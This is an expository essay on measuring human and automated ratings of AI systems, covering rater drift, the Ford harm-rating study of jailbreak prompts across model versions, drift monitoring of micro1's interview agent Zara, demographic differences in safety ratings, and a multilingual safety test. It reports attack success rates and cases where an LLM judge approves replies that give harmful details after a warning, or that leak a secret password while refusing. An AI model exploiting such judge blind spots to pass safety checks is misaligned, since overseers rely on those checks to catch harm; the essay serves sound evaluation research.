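Rescoring also gives a measure of intra-rater agreement, which language researchers rarely publish. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers in the field's main archive and found only 56 that reported it. That is still a small number, even though many of the other papers didn't involve human labels and so had no need to report it. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't report how long raters waited before scoring again, and in most of the rest, raters scored again in the same session, when they might have remembered their first answers.

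Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 200 items from four tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, and repeat the work two weeks later. Each person's two sets of labels matched 74.2% of the time on average, and no one exceeded 81.5%. Two different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time, so a person's earlier labels predicted their later ones only slightly better than another person's labels did. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items. Two earlier studies in their review found that people were less consistent after longer intervals.

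Detecting drift in a rater requires knowing the direction of their changed marks as well as their intra-rater agreement. Suppose a rater passes or fails 100 anchor replies twice and gives 74 of them the same mark both times. If 13 of the other 26 went from fail to pass and 13 from pass to fail, the rater is inconsistent but no more lenient than before. If 20 went from fail to pass and 6 from pass to fail, the pass rate has risen by 14 percentage points. Intra-rater agreement is 74% in both cases.

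Abercrombie and colleagues suggest reading the two kinds of agreement together.

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own labels | Stable differences of opinion | A straightforward task |
| Raters change their own labels | Ambiguous items or careless work | Shared errors, or a shift in values |

Drift in a whole group would appear in the bottom right cell of the table. They expect it to be rare, but mention the MeToo movement as an event that could change many people's judgements at once. Their experiment didn't support the full scheme. Two researchers labelled items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, but these labels did not explain which items had low agreement of either kind. The researchers' agreement with each other was also low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. The table can therefore suggest explanations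 but not prove them.

### Eight models and two groups of annotators

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, a study of harm ratings by Ford and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to compare versions of a system when the raters also change. Experts in attacking AI systems wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and each of these had a counterpart that used an image. In the first phase, 17 annotators rated the replies of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. In the second, 12 annotators rated the replies to the same prompts from the successors of those models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings.

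The design is strong within each phase because the prompts were identical, the annotators didn't know which model had written a reply, and each reply received about 16 ratings in the first phase and 12 in the second. An unusually strict annotator would have affected all four models in the phase alike.

The design is much weaker between phases. One of the study's statistical models lists 29 participants, which is 17 plus 12, so apparently nobody rated both phases, which means the plan isn't connected. Ford and colleagues could compare the phases only by assuming that both groups of annotators came from the same population and that their differences in severity average out.

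Individual annotators' severity has an estimated standard deviation of 0.60 logits. By chance alone, the difference in average severity between groups of 17 and 12 annotators would have a standard error of 0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12), or about 0.23. The reported standard errors are 0.23 to 0.24 for comparisons between GPT-4o and a second-phase model, but 0.06 to 0.07 for comparisons within the first phase. Nearly all the extra uncertainty therefore comes from the change of annotators, and adding more prompts would hardly reduce it. A shift of 0.23 logits would raise an annotator's chance of marking a reply as harmful from 20% to about 24%.

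The table below compares the older and newer models in each family. The percentages come from the study's counts of ratings. The last column averages the study's estimates for the two kinds of prompt, and a positive number means more harm.

| Family | Rated 2, "mildly harmful" | Rated 3 to 5 | All ratings above 1 | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.0% → 13.9% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 19.2% → 26.6% | +0.36 |
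| Claude | 4.9% → 11.0% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 10.7% → 19.1% | +0.72 |
| Pixtral | 9.0% → 11.5% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 62.4% → 54.9% | −0.61 |
| Qwen | 7.8% → 7.0% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 38.6% → 33.9% | −0.34 |

Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT and Claude families became more vulnerable and that Qwen and Pixtral became somewhat less so. With a standard error of about 0.23, the changes for GPT and Qwen are only about one and a half standard errors from zero, so a chance difference between the groups could explain either. Chance is a less likely explanation for the changes in Claude and Pixtral. But the statistical model did not fully converge, so the margins are approximate. The standard error also doesn't account for systematic differences between the two phases, such as different training or a general shift in what people regard as harmful.

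Comparisons between families are safer, because a group of raters that was harsher on everything would push all four families in the same direction and could not make two rise and two fall. If the second group was harsher by 0.36 logits, GPT didn't change overall and Pixtral improved by almost a full logit. The gap between GPT's change and Pixtral's is the same whether or not the second group was harsher.

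GPT's response to images is also hard to blame on the annotators. Attacks that used an image succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-4o and 27% against GPT-5, while the rate for text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%. The same people rated both kinds of reply without knowing which was which, so a generally harsher group would have raised both rates. (The study's main text gives GPT-4o success rates of 6.7% and 4.3%, which cannot be reconciled with an overall rate of 19%.)

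Even apart from the problem of the annotators, whether GPT became less safe depends on which ratings count as harmful. The rise in attack success from 19% to 27% came entirely from replies rated "mildly harmful", which count as successes in the study. More serious ratings became less common, with the share of "extremely harmful" ones falling from 5.2% to 1.4%, and GPT's average harm rating dropped slightly, from 1.49 to 1.46. For Claude, both mild and more serious ratings became more common, and the average rose from 1.21 to 1.33, so the conclusion that its replies became more harmful depends less on the cut-off.

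The models' refusal rates changed far more than their harm ratings. Annotators marked stock refusals in 62.8% of GPT-4o's ratings and 0.4% of GPT-5's. Differences in rater severity can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and the second group did use the refusal label, applying it in 40% of its ratings of Qwen Omni. These counts also contradict the study's explanation that Claude was safest because it refused so often. Stock refusals made up only 12.9% of ratings for the older Claude model and about 1.4% for the newer one, and most of their other replies were also harmless.

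The loss of refusals makes the change of annotators a bigger problem for GPT. Almost anyone would rate a stock refusal as 1, but raters are much more likely to disagree about a careful answer to a dangerous request. A group that was quicker to call replies "mildly harmful" would therefore mark down GPT-5 far more than GPT-4o, and a single severity figure for each annotator can't correct for that. To check for this, Ford and colleagues could have the second group rate a random sample of first-phase replies, mixed with newer ones and with no sign of which phase each came from.

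## What happened when a company tracked one agent with overlapping reviewers?

The company in Zhang and Esposito's study, micro1, recruits people to help train AI models and for other remote jobs. Its agent, Zara, interviews applicants over live video, asks questions suited to the job and follows up on their answers. Job records suggest Zara ran between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week during the study, so even a rare fault could harm many applications.

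The study is not independent of the company. Esposito and Zhang (2026) had already used micro1's data in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, and micro1's page for that paper lists Esposito as the company's chief economist and Zhang under Harvard University. Both also wrote with Ali Ansari, micro1's founder and chief executive. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argued in *No Last Mile* that companies will still need human evaluators as models improve. micro1 sells evaluation and drift monitoring for AI agents, which one of its sales directors promotes in *The AI Scaling Bottleneck* (Kaur, 2026). The company therefore has a commercial interest in the October 2026 working paper's findings that agents change without warning and that old evaluations soon go out of date.

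### How the reviewers scored the interviews

Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews from 26 March to 24 August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Their score sheet had nine families of checks: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency (delays before Zara replies), speech pacing, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and interview outcome. A recording's score for each family is the share of those checks it passed, and the *stability index* is the average of the nine scores. Zhang and Esposito express the index in standard deviations (SD), so a difference of 1 is about the usual spread between recordings.

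Reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged *critical failures*, such as lost data or a dropped session. Of the recordings with a critical failure, 73% were flagged because sound and picture were badly out of sync.

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took roughly half of each batch, so A and B had nine batches in common. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all in the batch of 21 May.

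### A stricter reviewer who flagged fewer serious failures

In the batches they shared, B's index scores averaged 0.79 SD lower than A's. Yet B flagged critical failures in only 2.0% of his recordings, while A flagged them in 5.0% of hers. Part of that difference arose because A also scored the spring batches, when such failures were more common, but B's rate was still 2.2 percentage points lower in the batches they shared.

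The gap on the index also varied greatly between families. B scored latency 1.40 SD lower than A, but conversation structure only 0.13 SD lower, and they largely agreed about freezes, interruptions and synchronisation. Zhang and Esposito suggest that reviewers agree when a check records whether something happened, such as the video freezing, and disagree when they must judge a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

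The reviewers' disagreement about latency could easily have misdirected the company's engineers. Across all reviewers, 45% of recordings lost points for latency, but by A's standard the share fell from 28% to 11% over the study. B must therefore have deducted points for latency in well over half of his recordings. Engineers relying on his scores would have had reason to work on delays, while A found far more problems with conversation structure.

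The batch a recording came from explains 1.4% of the variation in index scores, and batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%. The 1.4% understates how much the agent changed, because B's arrival had made the batch averages more alike. Corrected for reviewer differences, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.89 for individual recordings, which would put the batch's share nearer 5%. Even so, the choice of reviewer affected a recording's score more than its date did, and most of the variation came from other sources.

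### Why the raw scores showed no improvement

| Outcome | Raw change per month | Corrected for reviewers | Reviewer A's scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | +0.002 SD | +0.102 SD | +0.124 SD |
| Critical failures | −1.16 points | −0.78 points | −0.97 points |
| Overall impression | +0.059 SD | +0.034 SD | +0.037 SD |

The raw index was almost flat, but the corrected one rose by 0.102 SD a month, with a standard error of 0.021. The two differ because B's share of the scoring grew while the agent was improving. By 10 August he was scoring 112 of the 260 recordings in the batch, or 43%. He scored 0.79 SD lower than A, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 SD. Between 9 May and 10 August the corrected index rose by 0.48 SD, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD.

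B's arrival had the opposite effect on critical failures. He flagged fewer of them, so the raw figures exaggerated the fall. After correction, the trends in critical failures and overall impression are both small enough to be due to chance.

Single batches are noisy, so Zhang and Esposito also smoothed the corrected index by giving more weight to precise batches and drawing on neighbouring ones. The smoothed index rose by 0.53 SD between the end of March and 10 August. Most of the rise came from a few families. The share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, and the share with a synchronisation fault fell from 16% to almost zero. Only the change in conversation structure remains statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing nine families at once. Pacing, coherence and freezes did not change, but they had almost no room to improve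 because at least 98% of recordings already had full marks.

Critical failures followed a different course, with their smoothed rate rising from 2.8% in March to 6.3% around 9 May, then falling to 2.5% by August. The index rose by 0.20 SD around a release on 12 April, while critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The release may have fixed minor faults and introduced a serious one. But the recording software also had a defect that could overwrite the first part of an interview when an applicant reconnected, so Zara may not have caused some of these failures.

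The company's summary showed a critical failure rate of zero for the last batch, which contained only 35 recordings. If the true rate were still 2.5%, a batch that small would show no critical failures about 41% of the time.

A's overall impression of the interviews did not improve as the index rose. Zhang and Esposito write that it drifted down, but their regression gives a slight rise, smaller than its standard error, so it was probably flat. Zara may have passed more checks without giving a noticeably better interview.

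The checklist could also miss a serious decline. micro1 tested changes on a separate version of Zara before releasing them, and one reviewer scored almost all of those recordings. Between spring and early summer, the test version's average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while its index barely moved, from 0.02 to −0.11 SD. The decline never reached the public version.

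### Could the reviewers or the applicants have changed instead?

The correction for reviewers assumes that A and B received equally difficult interviews and that the gap between their scores stayed the same. But the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across the nine shared batches, which is more than chance would normally produce (p = 0.015). It was smallest on 1 June, when B scored about half of the batch. Correcting his scores by the usual 0.79 SD put the estimate for that batch about 0.13 SD above A's own average. That error is as large as the 0.12 SD improvement around a release in late July, so the corrected figures don't reliably show small changes between neighbouring batches.

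The error matters less for the five-month trend. The gap was 0.66 SD when B joined and 0.68 SD in the last complete batch, so neither reviewer became noticeably stricter relative to the other over the whole period. A's uncorrected scores also show the improvement.

But A's standard may have changed. Nobody else scored the batches before 21 May, so her early scores can't be compared with another reviewer's. The largest shift in the corrected index, 0.34 SD, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, just after she stopped working alone. If she had rescored some March recordings in August, the company could have tested whether her standard had changed.

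The applicants changed over time. Software jobs accounted for 17% of interviews in March and 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44% for those posted in August. The analysis can't correct for these changes because the recordings don't include information about the job or the applicant's computer and connection. If later applicants had better connections, synchronisation faults could have fallen without any change to Zara.

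Zhang and Esposito think the applicants are unlikely to account for the whole improvement, because it was concentrated in the families that engineers had worked on. But the timing of the improvement only loosely matches that of the engineers' work. Conversation structure improved most between 9 May and 1 June, when there was no release, and the engineers' June work did not reach the public version until late July.

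### How long an evaluation stays useful

Zara's logged releases came on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's index moved as much between releases as across them, though it should have stayed level between releases if nothing else had affected the agent. They suggest that someone may have changed a setting without logging it, that the supplier may have updated the underlying model without changing its name, or that the mix of interviews may have changed.

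To estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date, they treat the agent's state as taking a random step up or down each week. If the variance of a weekly step is q, and the uncertainty just after an evaluation has variance P, then the uncertainty h weeks later has variance

P + qh.

They estimate that the standard deviation of a weekly step, excluding movement across releases, is 0.086 SD on the index, so q is about 0.0074. Their published forecasts imply that P is about 0.003.

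| Weeks since the last evaluation | Variance, P + qh | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.062 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.092 | 0.30 |

After about five weeks the standard deviation reaches 0.20, the size of the change around the April release, which was the largest of the three. Zhang and Esposito conclude that by then the company could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened. Under their model, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the agent was by then more than 0.20 SD better or worse than the last evaluation indicated.

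How long an evaluation stays useful depends heavily on D, the smallest change the operator cares about. The evaluation lasts (D² − P)/q weeks, so an operator who needed to know about changes of 0.10 SD would have only about one week.

The five-week figure is also very imprecise, because 14 batches contain little information about how fast the agent usually changes. The 95% confidence interval for the weekly movement would allow anything from 1 to 21 weeks. The figure also assumes a steady series of random steps, which doesn't describe what happened very well. It rests largely on one unexplained jump in late May. When Zhang and Esposito let the index jump freely then, as well as at the releases, their estimate of the remaining weekly movement fell to zero, though the data would still allow up to 0.151 SD.

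How often to evaluate depends on cost as well as drift. Suppose each batch costs c, and each unit of variance costs the operator κ a week through decisions based on out-of-date evidence. If the operator evaluates every h weeks, the variance added by drift grows from 0 to qh and averages qh/2, so the weekly cost is roughly

c/h + κqh/2.

This leaves out the error in each evaluation, which matters little if the batches are large enough. The cost is lowest when h = √(2c/κq).

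Suppose the shop pays $200 to have a batch of its assistant's replies scored, and each week without an evaluation adds $25 to its expected weekly losses (so κq = 25). The best interval is √(400/25), or four weeks. The shop then spends $50 a week on evaluation and loses an average of $50 a week, for a total of $100. Evaluating every two weeks or every eight weeks would cost $125. If the typical weekly movement were twice as large, q would be four times as large and the best interval would fall to two weeks. Zhang and Esposito didn't know how much micro1 lost through out-of-date evidence, so they could not say whether evaluating every two weeks was right for Zara.

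### Did complaints fall too?

Reviewers' scores for an agent can rise without its users noticing a difference. To check the scores independently, Zhang and Esposito used daily counts of support tickets (requests for help or complaints) from 5 May to 17 September. Applicants filed an average of 46 tickets a day about interviews, while the company received 312 a day about technical issues in general.

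The number of interview tickets rose by 3.7% a month, an increase small enough to be due to chance, while the number of interviews roughly doubled between May and September. Zhang and Esposito therefore compared interview tickets with technical tickets, which the same people file through the same system. A surge in traffic or a change in how staff sort tickets should affect both kinds. Interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets, and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews.

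This supports the view that at least part of the improvement was real, because more lenient reviewers would raise the index but would not stop applicants from complaining. The support is modest, however, because the result depends on which dates are included. If the analysis stops at the end of August, interview tickets fall by 8.0% a month relative to technical tickets and by 3.8% relative to interviews, and chance could explain either decline.

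The timing doesn't match well either. The index made its largest jump around the end of May, but tickets per interview rose in June and July before falling. The ticket records also start too late to show whether complaints increased after the April release. Zhang and Esposito split the period at five different dates and found each time that the index was higher and the ticket ratio lower after the split. But any steadily rising series and any steadily falling one would pass this test, even if they were unrelated.

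Fewer complaints don't necessarily mean fewer failures, because many people who have a bad interview never report it. The decline in referrals, if it had any effect, probably increased the number of tickets per interview, because applicants who know nobody at the company may be more willing to complain.

### Did the evaluations cause the improvement?

An evaluation can improve an agent only if someone acts on it. At micro1, new scores arrived about every two weeks, but the public version of Zara changed only three times in five months, and no entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding. Code changes also did not cluster in the days after reviewers finished a batch, as they might have if engineers were responding to the scores. Of the 27 groups of code changes, 63% came within a week of that point, compared with 67% expected by chance.

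That test could easily have missed a real effect. Zhang and Esposito simulated a company in which every code change came within three weeks after a finding, and the test detected the connection only 37% of the time. They also had no unevaluated part of the service to compare against. For both reasons, they don't claim that the evaluations made Zara better.

Instead, they calculate how much of the reduction in interview tickets the evaluations would have to account for to cover the reviewers' pay, which averaged $7,806 a month. In September, micro1 received about 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if their ratio to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If handling a ticket costs $100, the evaluations must account for at least 18% of this reduction. If it costs $25, they must account for at least 73%.

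These figures favour the evaluations because they leave out the engineers' time and use September's reduction, which was much larger than the average from June to September. To find out what the evaluations contributed, Zhang and Esposito suggest that a company record which finding led to each code change and vary how intensively it evaluates the agent from one period to another. Evaluating the agent for only some groups of users would not work, because every group uses the same agent and would benefit from the same repairs.

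## What do raters from different backgrounds add?

micro1's two main reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. If the company had hired ten more reviewers with A's expectations, it would have measured A's standard more precisely without learning how the pauses struck anyone else. More raters reduce chance error. More varied raters can also reveal behaviour that one group notices and another does not.

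Suppose two equally large groups judge whether replies from two versions of an assistant are unsafe.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A calls unsafe | 10% | 5% |
| Group B calls unsafe | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |

The average is unchanged, although the assistant has changed for both groups. It might have dropped some blunt replies that everyone disliked (5% of the total) and started making jokes about religion that only group B minds (10%). With 800 independent ratings per version, each average has a standard error of about one percentage point. Collecting 80,000 would reduce that to about a tenth of a point and make the operator even more confident that nothing had happened. An operator who recruited only from group A would report that unsafe replies had halved, while one who recruited only from group B would report that they had risen by half.

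### Safety ratings by demographic group

Few datasets have enough ratings of each output to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for such comparisons, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, DICES-350, 123 people in the United States answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations. A "yes" to any question meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe. In the other part, DICES-990, raters in the United States and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, compared with the three to five that most such projects collect.

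Google's own safety experts also labelled DICES-350, and they were much stricter than the wider pool of raters. In 30% of the conversations the experts said "unsafe" and most raters said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. An operator who replaced such experts with the wider pool would see the share of conversations labelled unsafe fall by 26 percentage points, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

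Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used DICES-350 to test whether members of a demographic group agree more with each other than with outsiders. Their *group association index* is

index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else.

The researchers measured agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with outsiders with a similar coefficient that pairs each member with someone outside the group. An index of 1 means the group label makes no difference to agreement. To check whether a result could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recorded how often the shuffled groups gave a result as extreme as the real one.

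Neither age nor gender made a significant difference on its own, but some combinations of race and gender did.

| Group | People | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

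White men agreed with each other partly because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". White women agreed less among themselves than with raters outside their group, and so did Asian women, so each of those labels groups people with quite different views. Agreement was low in every group in the table. Even Latine women's 0.238 is far below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for tentative conclusions.

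Which group differences matter depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, a collection of social media comments that more than 4,000 people in 21 countries had rated for offensiveness, and found that both age and region mattered. The index was 1.31 for North Americans and 1.36 for people from sub-Saharan Africa.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of ratings of AI-generated images and the most direct successor to DICES. It has about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 images, and its recruiters balanced the rater pool across combinations of characteristics. Black raters' judgements of bias were closer to those of raters who apply a safety policy, while Latinx raters disagreed more about explicit content. DIVE did not record the policy raters' backgrounds, so it can't show whether their judgements reflect the policy or those backgrounds. *Do Large Language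 Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) used language models to expand the DICES prompts to 43,050 samples, which added topics but no new human judgements.

### How much does a group label explain?

A *multilevel model* estimates the effects of raters, items and groups together. It gives each rater a severity, as the rater equation does, and adds a term for each item. The analyst then adds terms for age, gender, ethnicity or culture and checks how much of the variance in severity they explain. These models can use every rating in an unbalanced dataset, whereas a simple comparison needs enough people in every group. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applied seven Bayesian versions to the DICES conversations. It found that race, gender and age influence ratings in combination, and that their effects also depend on how harmful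 the conversation is. This agrees with Prabhakaran and colleagues' results, but both analyses used DICES, so it isn't independent confirmation.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographical background of raters, and found only eight. Demographic labels improved predictions significantly in six of the eight, and so did *cultural zone*, a grouping of countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. But on average, demographics reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25%, and cultural zone by 5.08%. Either reduction lowers the standard deviation by only about 2.5%, so nearly all the differences in severity were between people with the same labels.

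Group labels can still matter a great deal for particular items. The model's group terms measure whether a group is harsher overall, but two equally harsh groups can object to different things. For example, one comment in D3 attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from countries with secular values found it offensive, but all five from countries with traditional values did.

To estimate how common such items are, Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. An item counted as *culturally sensitive* if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe. These items made up between 10.9% and 13.9% of the four larger datasets that allowed the comparison. Without raters from that one quadrant, they would have been labelled safe.

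Some of these items may be the product of chance, because a quadrant could count with as few as three ratings. If two quadrants had three raters each, and every rater had the same 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, the rule would still flag about 17% of items as culturally sensitive. The four datasets averaged 26 to 52 ratings per item, so chance should matter less there, but a stricter threshold lowered the overall rate to about 3%. There is good evidence that such items exist, but much weaker evidence of how many there are.

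### Raters who hold their own conversations

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries described their backgrounds and preferences, then talked to language models and rated the replies. The participants included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply because they wanted participants to apply their own standards.

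Each PRISM conversation is rated only by the person who held it. If Mexicans give a model lower scores than Britons do, they may be stricter, or they may have asked about other subjects and received worse replies. PRISM is therefore good for discovering what different people ask and how satisfied they are, but it can't separate differences in the model's behaviour from differences in the raters' standards. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) partly fills this gap with Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. About two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. The candidate replies were also generated to differ from one another more than a model's usual answers do, since raters can't reveal different preferences if all the choices are alike.

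Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, compared 28 models using judgments from 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, then picked a winner or declared a tie. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

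Both models received identical messages, so the comparison within each conversation is fair. But participants chose their own topics, so younger and older participants' rankings may differ because they tested different abilities rather than because they have different tastes. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and has an interest in showing that varied samples matter.

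Their results also show a limit of open conversation as a safety test. On trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations may never have touched on anything risky. Either way, so many ties leave little data for comparing groups of raters.

### Ten languages, two models

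National teams can bring knowledge that a single testing organisation lacks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Singapore's institute led the work and ran two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The partners helped translate more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A third language model judged the replies, and people from the institutes checked its verdicts in their own languages.

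Humans and the automated judge disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of replies), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). They disagreed on at most 5% of replies in four of the ten languages. The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, because the judge often took the warning at face value.

The Japanese team published a full breakdown for 400 replies from each model to one set of prompts.

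| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable to the human annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable to the automated judge | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable to both | 41 | 11 |

The annotators found 111 replies unacceptable. The judge missed 59 of these and rejected no others. On these prompts, an operator could have trusted the judge's rejections but not its approvals. If the operator had switched from human annotators to the judge between versions, the rate of unacceptable replies would have appeared to fall by about half or more.

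The higher disagreement in Japanese doesn't necessarily mean the judge was worse at Japanese. Annotators from different institutes handled different languages, and the Japanese team used its own three-level scale for these prompts. Some languages had only one annotator, and a strict one could make the judge look lenient in that language alone. The Japanese annotators also knew which model had written each reply and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced them.

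In one case, the French and English replies gave similar outlines of how someone might disable copyright protection. The English annotator found the outline too vague to act on, but the French annotator did not. Vij and colleagues report that differences in content explained over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages. The rest, up to a fifth, may reflect differences between the annotators. Having bilingual people score both versions of the same replies would help separate the two causes.

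The national teams were also not fully independent of one another. Japan and Australia ran their own tests, but Singapore wrote the annotation guide and led the overall analysis. Kenya's team annotated the Kiswahili replies and wrote that part of the analysis, but according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. A fault in the shared prompts or guide could therefore have affected every language. The network's next joint test, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes, covered AI agents in nine languages. It used two automated judges, annotators recorded more about each reply, and France and Korea ran separate variations.

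### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers who treat disagreement as error want a dependable measurement. In their view, if two raters give the same reply different scores, at least one has misread it, misunderstood the scale or made a mistake, so they recommend clearer rules, training and cross-checks. Less noise lets an operator detect smaller changes in the system, and a company deciding whether to release a version needs one standard it can apply every time.

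Researchers who treat disagreement as information argue that some questions have no single correct answer. Prabhakaran and colleagues say that a majority vote pushes minority views aside, and Aroyo and colleagues do not assume that differences between raters are a bias to remove. On this view, training raters to agree can produce ratings that are very consistent but reflect the opinions of whoever wrote the rules.

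There is a strong case for treating disagreement about plain questions of fact as error. One French prompt in the joint test contained a password, "Delta012", that the model was supposed to keep secret. The model refused to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012". The judge counted this as a success, although the reply plainly contained the secret. Raters from different backgrounds can still help with factual questions by contributing what they know. The Cantonese annotator, who worked in Canada, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* is out of copyright there, so a prompt meant to test misuse no longer did.

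Safety questions often combine fact and judgement. Raters can mostly treat whether a reply contains instructions as a question of fact, but they have to judge how much detail makes those instructions dangerous. A clearer rule could have settled the disagreement between the French and English annotators, but someone would still have had to choose the threshold.

An annotator can also apply a rule while disagreeing with it, and a table of scores would not show the disagreement. One model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure and warned against misuse. The Cantonese annotator marked the reply acceptable, as the guidelines seemed to require, but found that definition of acceptable questionable. Elsewhere in the joint test, annotators rejected replies that gave harmful details after a warning. Clearer guidelines should remove some of this inconsistency, but the annotator's objection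 to the rule would remain.

Disagreement about style is usually better treated as information than as error. Young and old participants who prefer different models are not mistaken, and training them to agree would remove the difference the operator wanted to learn about. The exception is an operator with a fixed house style, because whether a reply follows the style guide is closer to a factual question, and trained raters can answer it more consistently than untrained ones.

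### What repeated ratings can separate

Asking the same people again helps distinguish a lasting difference from a slip. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups judge one reply, and 70 in group A but 30 in group B call it unsafe. They judge it again some weeks later, without seeing their first answers.

| Second round | People who repeat their own answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Again 70 and 30 | 95% | Most people hold a stable view, and the groups differ |
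| Again 70 and 30 | 58% | Individuals are undecided, but the groups lean in different directions |
| 50 and 50 | Any share | Something temporary, such as a news story, affected the first round |

Random answers with the same leanings would give the same 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). In that case we can learn little from a single person's answer, but the difference between the groups is real. An operator who dismissed all inconsistent raters as careless would lose that difference.

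Repeat ratings may not reveal that someone has misunderstood the scale, because they may misunderstand it the same way twice, so raters should also give reasons for some of their scores. In the joint test, Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other about borderline replies, and one changed their mind on a second reading. Such cases probably involve both real differences and uncertainty.

In DICES-350, each rater judged each conversation only once. A multilevel model of such data treats both a rater's firm opinion about a particular conversation and a random slip as noise. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences from rater error. They removed 19 raters for poor work, using signs such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label for every conversation. This was sensible, but a rater who sincerely found every conversation safe would also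 have given them all the same label.

*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical method that doesn't need repeat ratings. It assumes that careful raters give the label that is correct for their own group and careless raters answer at random, then uses the whole dataset to estimate how careful each person is. As the groups disagreed more, older methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels but stayed accurate for the majority. The new method depends on knowing which division matters. If opinions split by religion and the dataset records only age, it may classify a religious minority as careless.

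### Small groups, weak labels and changing recruitment

Dividing raters by several characteristics at once produces very small groups. DICES-350 had 104 raters after the removals, but only nine white men and two white millennials. In a group of nine, one person's answer changes the share who call a conversation unsafe by 11 percentage points. Analysts who test many small groups will also find some apparent differences by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues found significant indices for all five groups in the table above, but only the index for white men remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

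Multilevel models reduce this problem by pulling a small group's estimate towards the overall average. This prevents many false alarms, but it can make a real difference look smaller than it is. Recruiting more people from the small group is more reliable, though it costs more.

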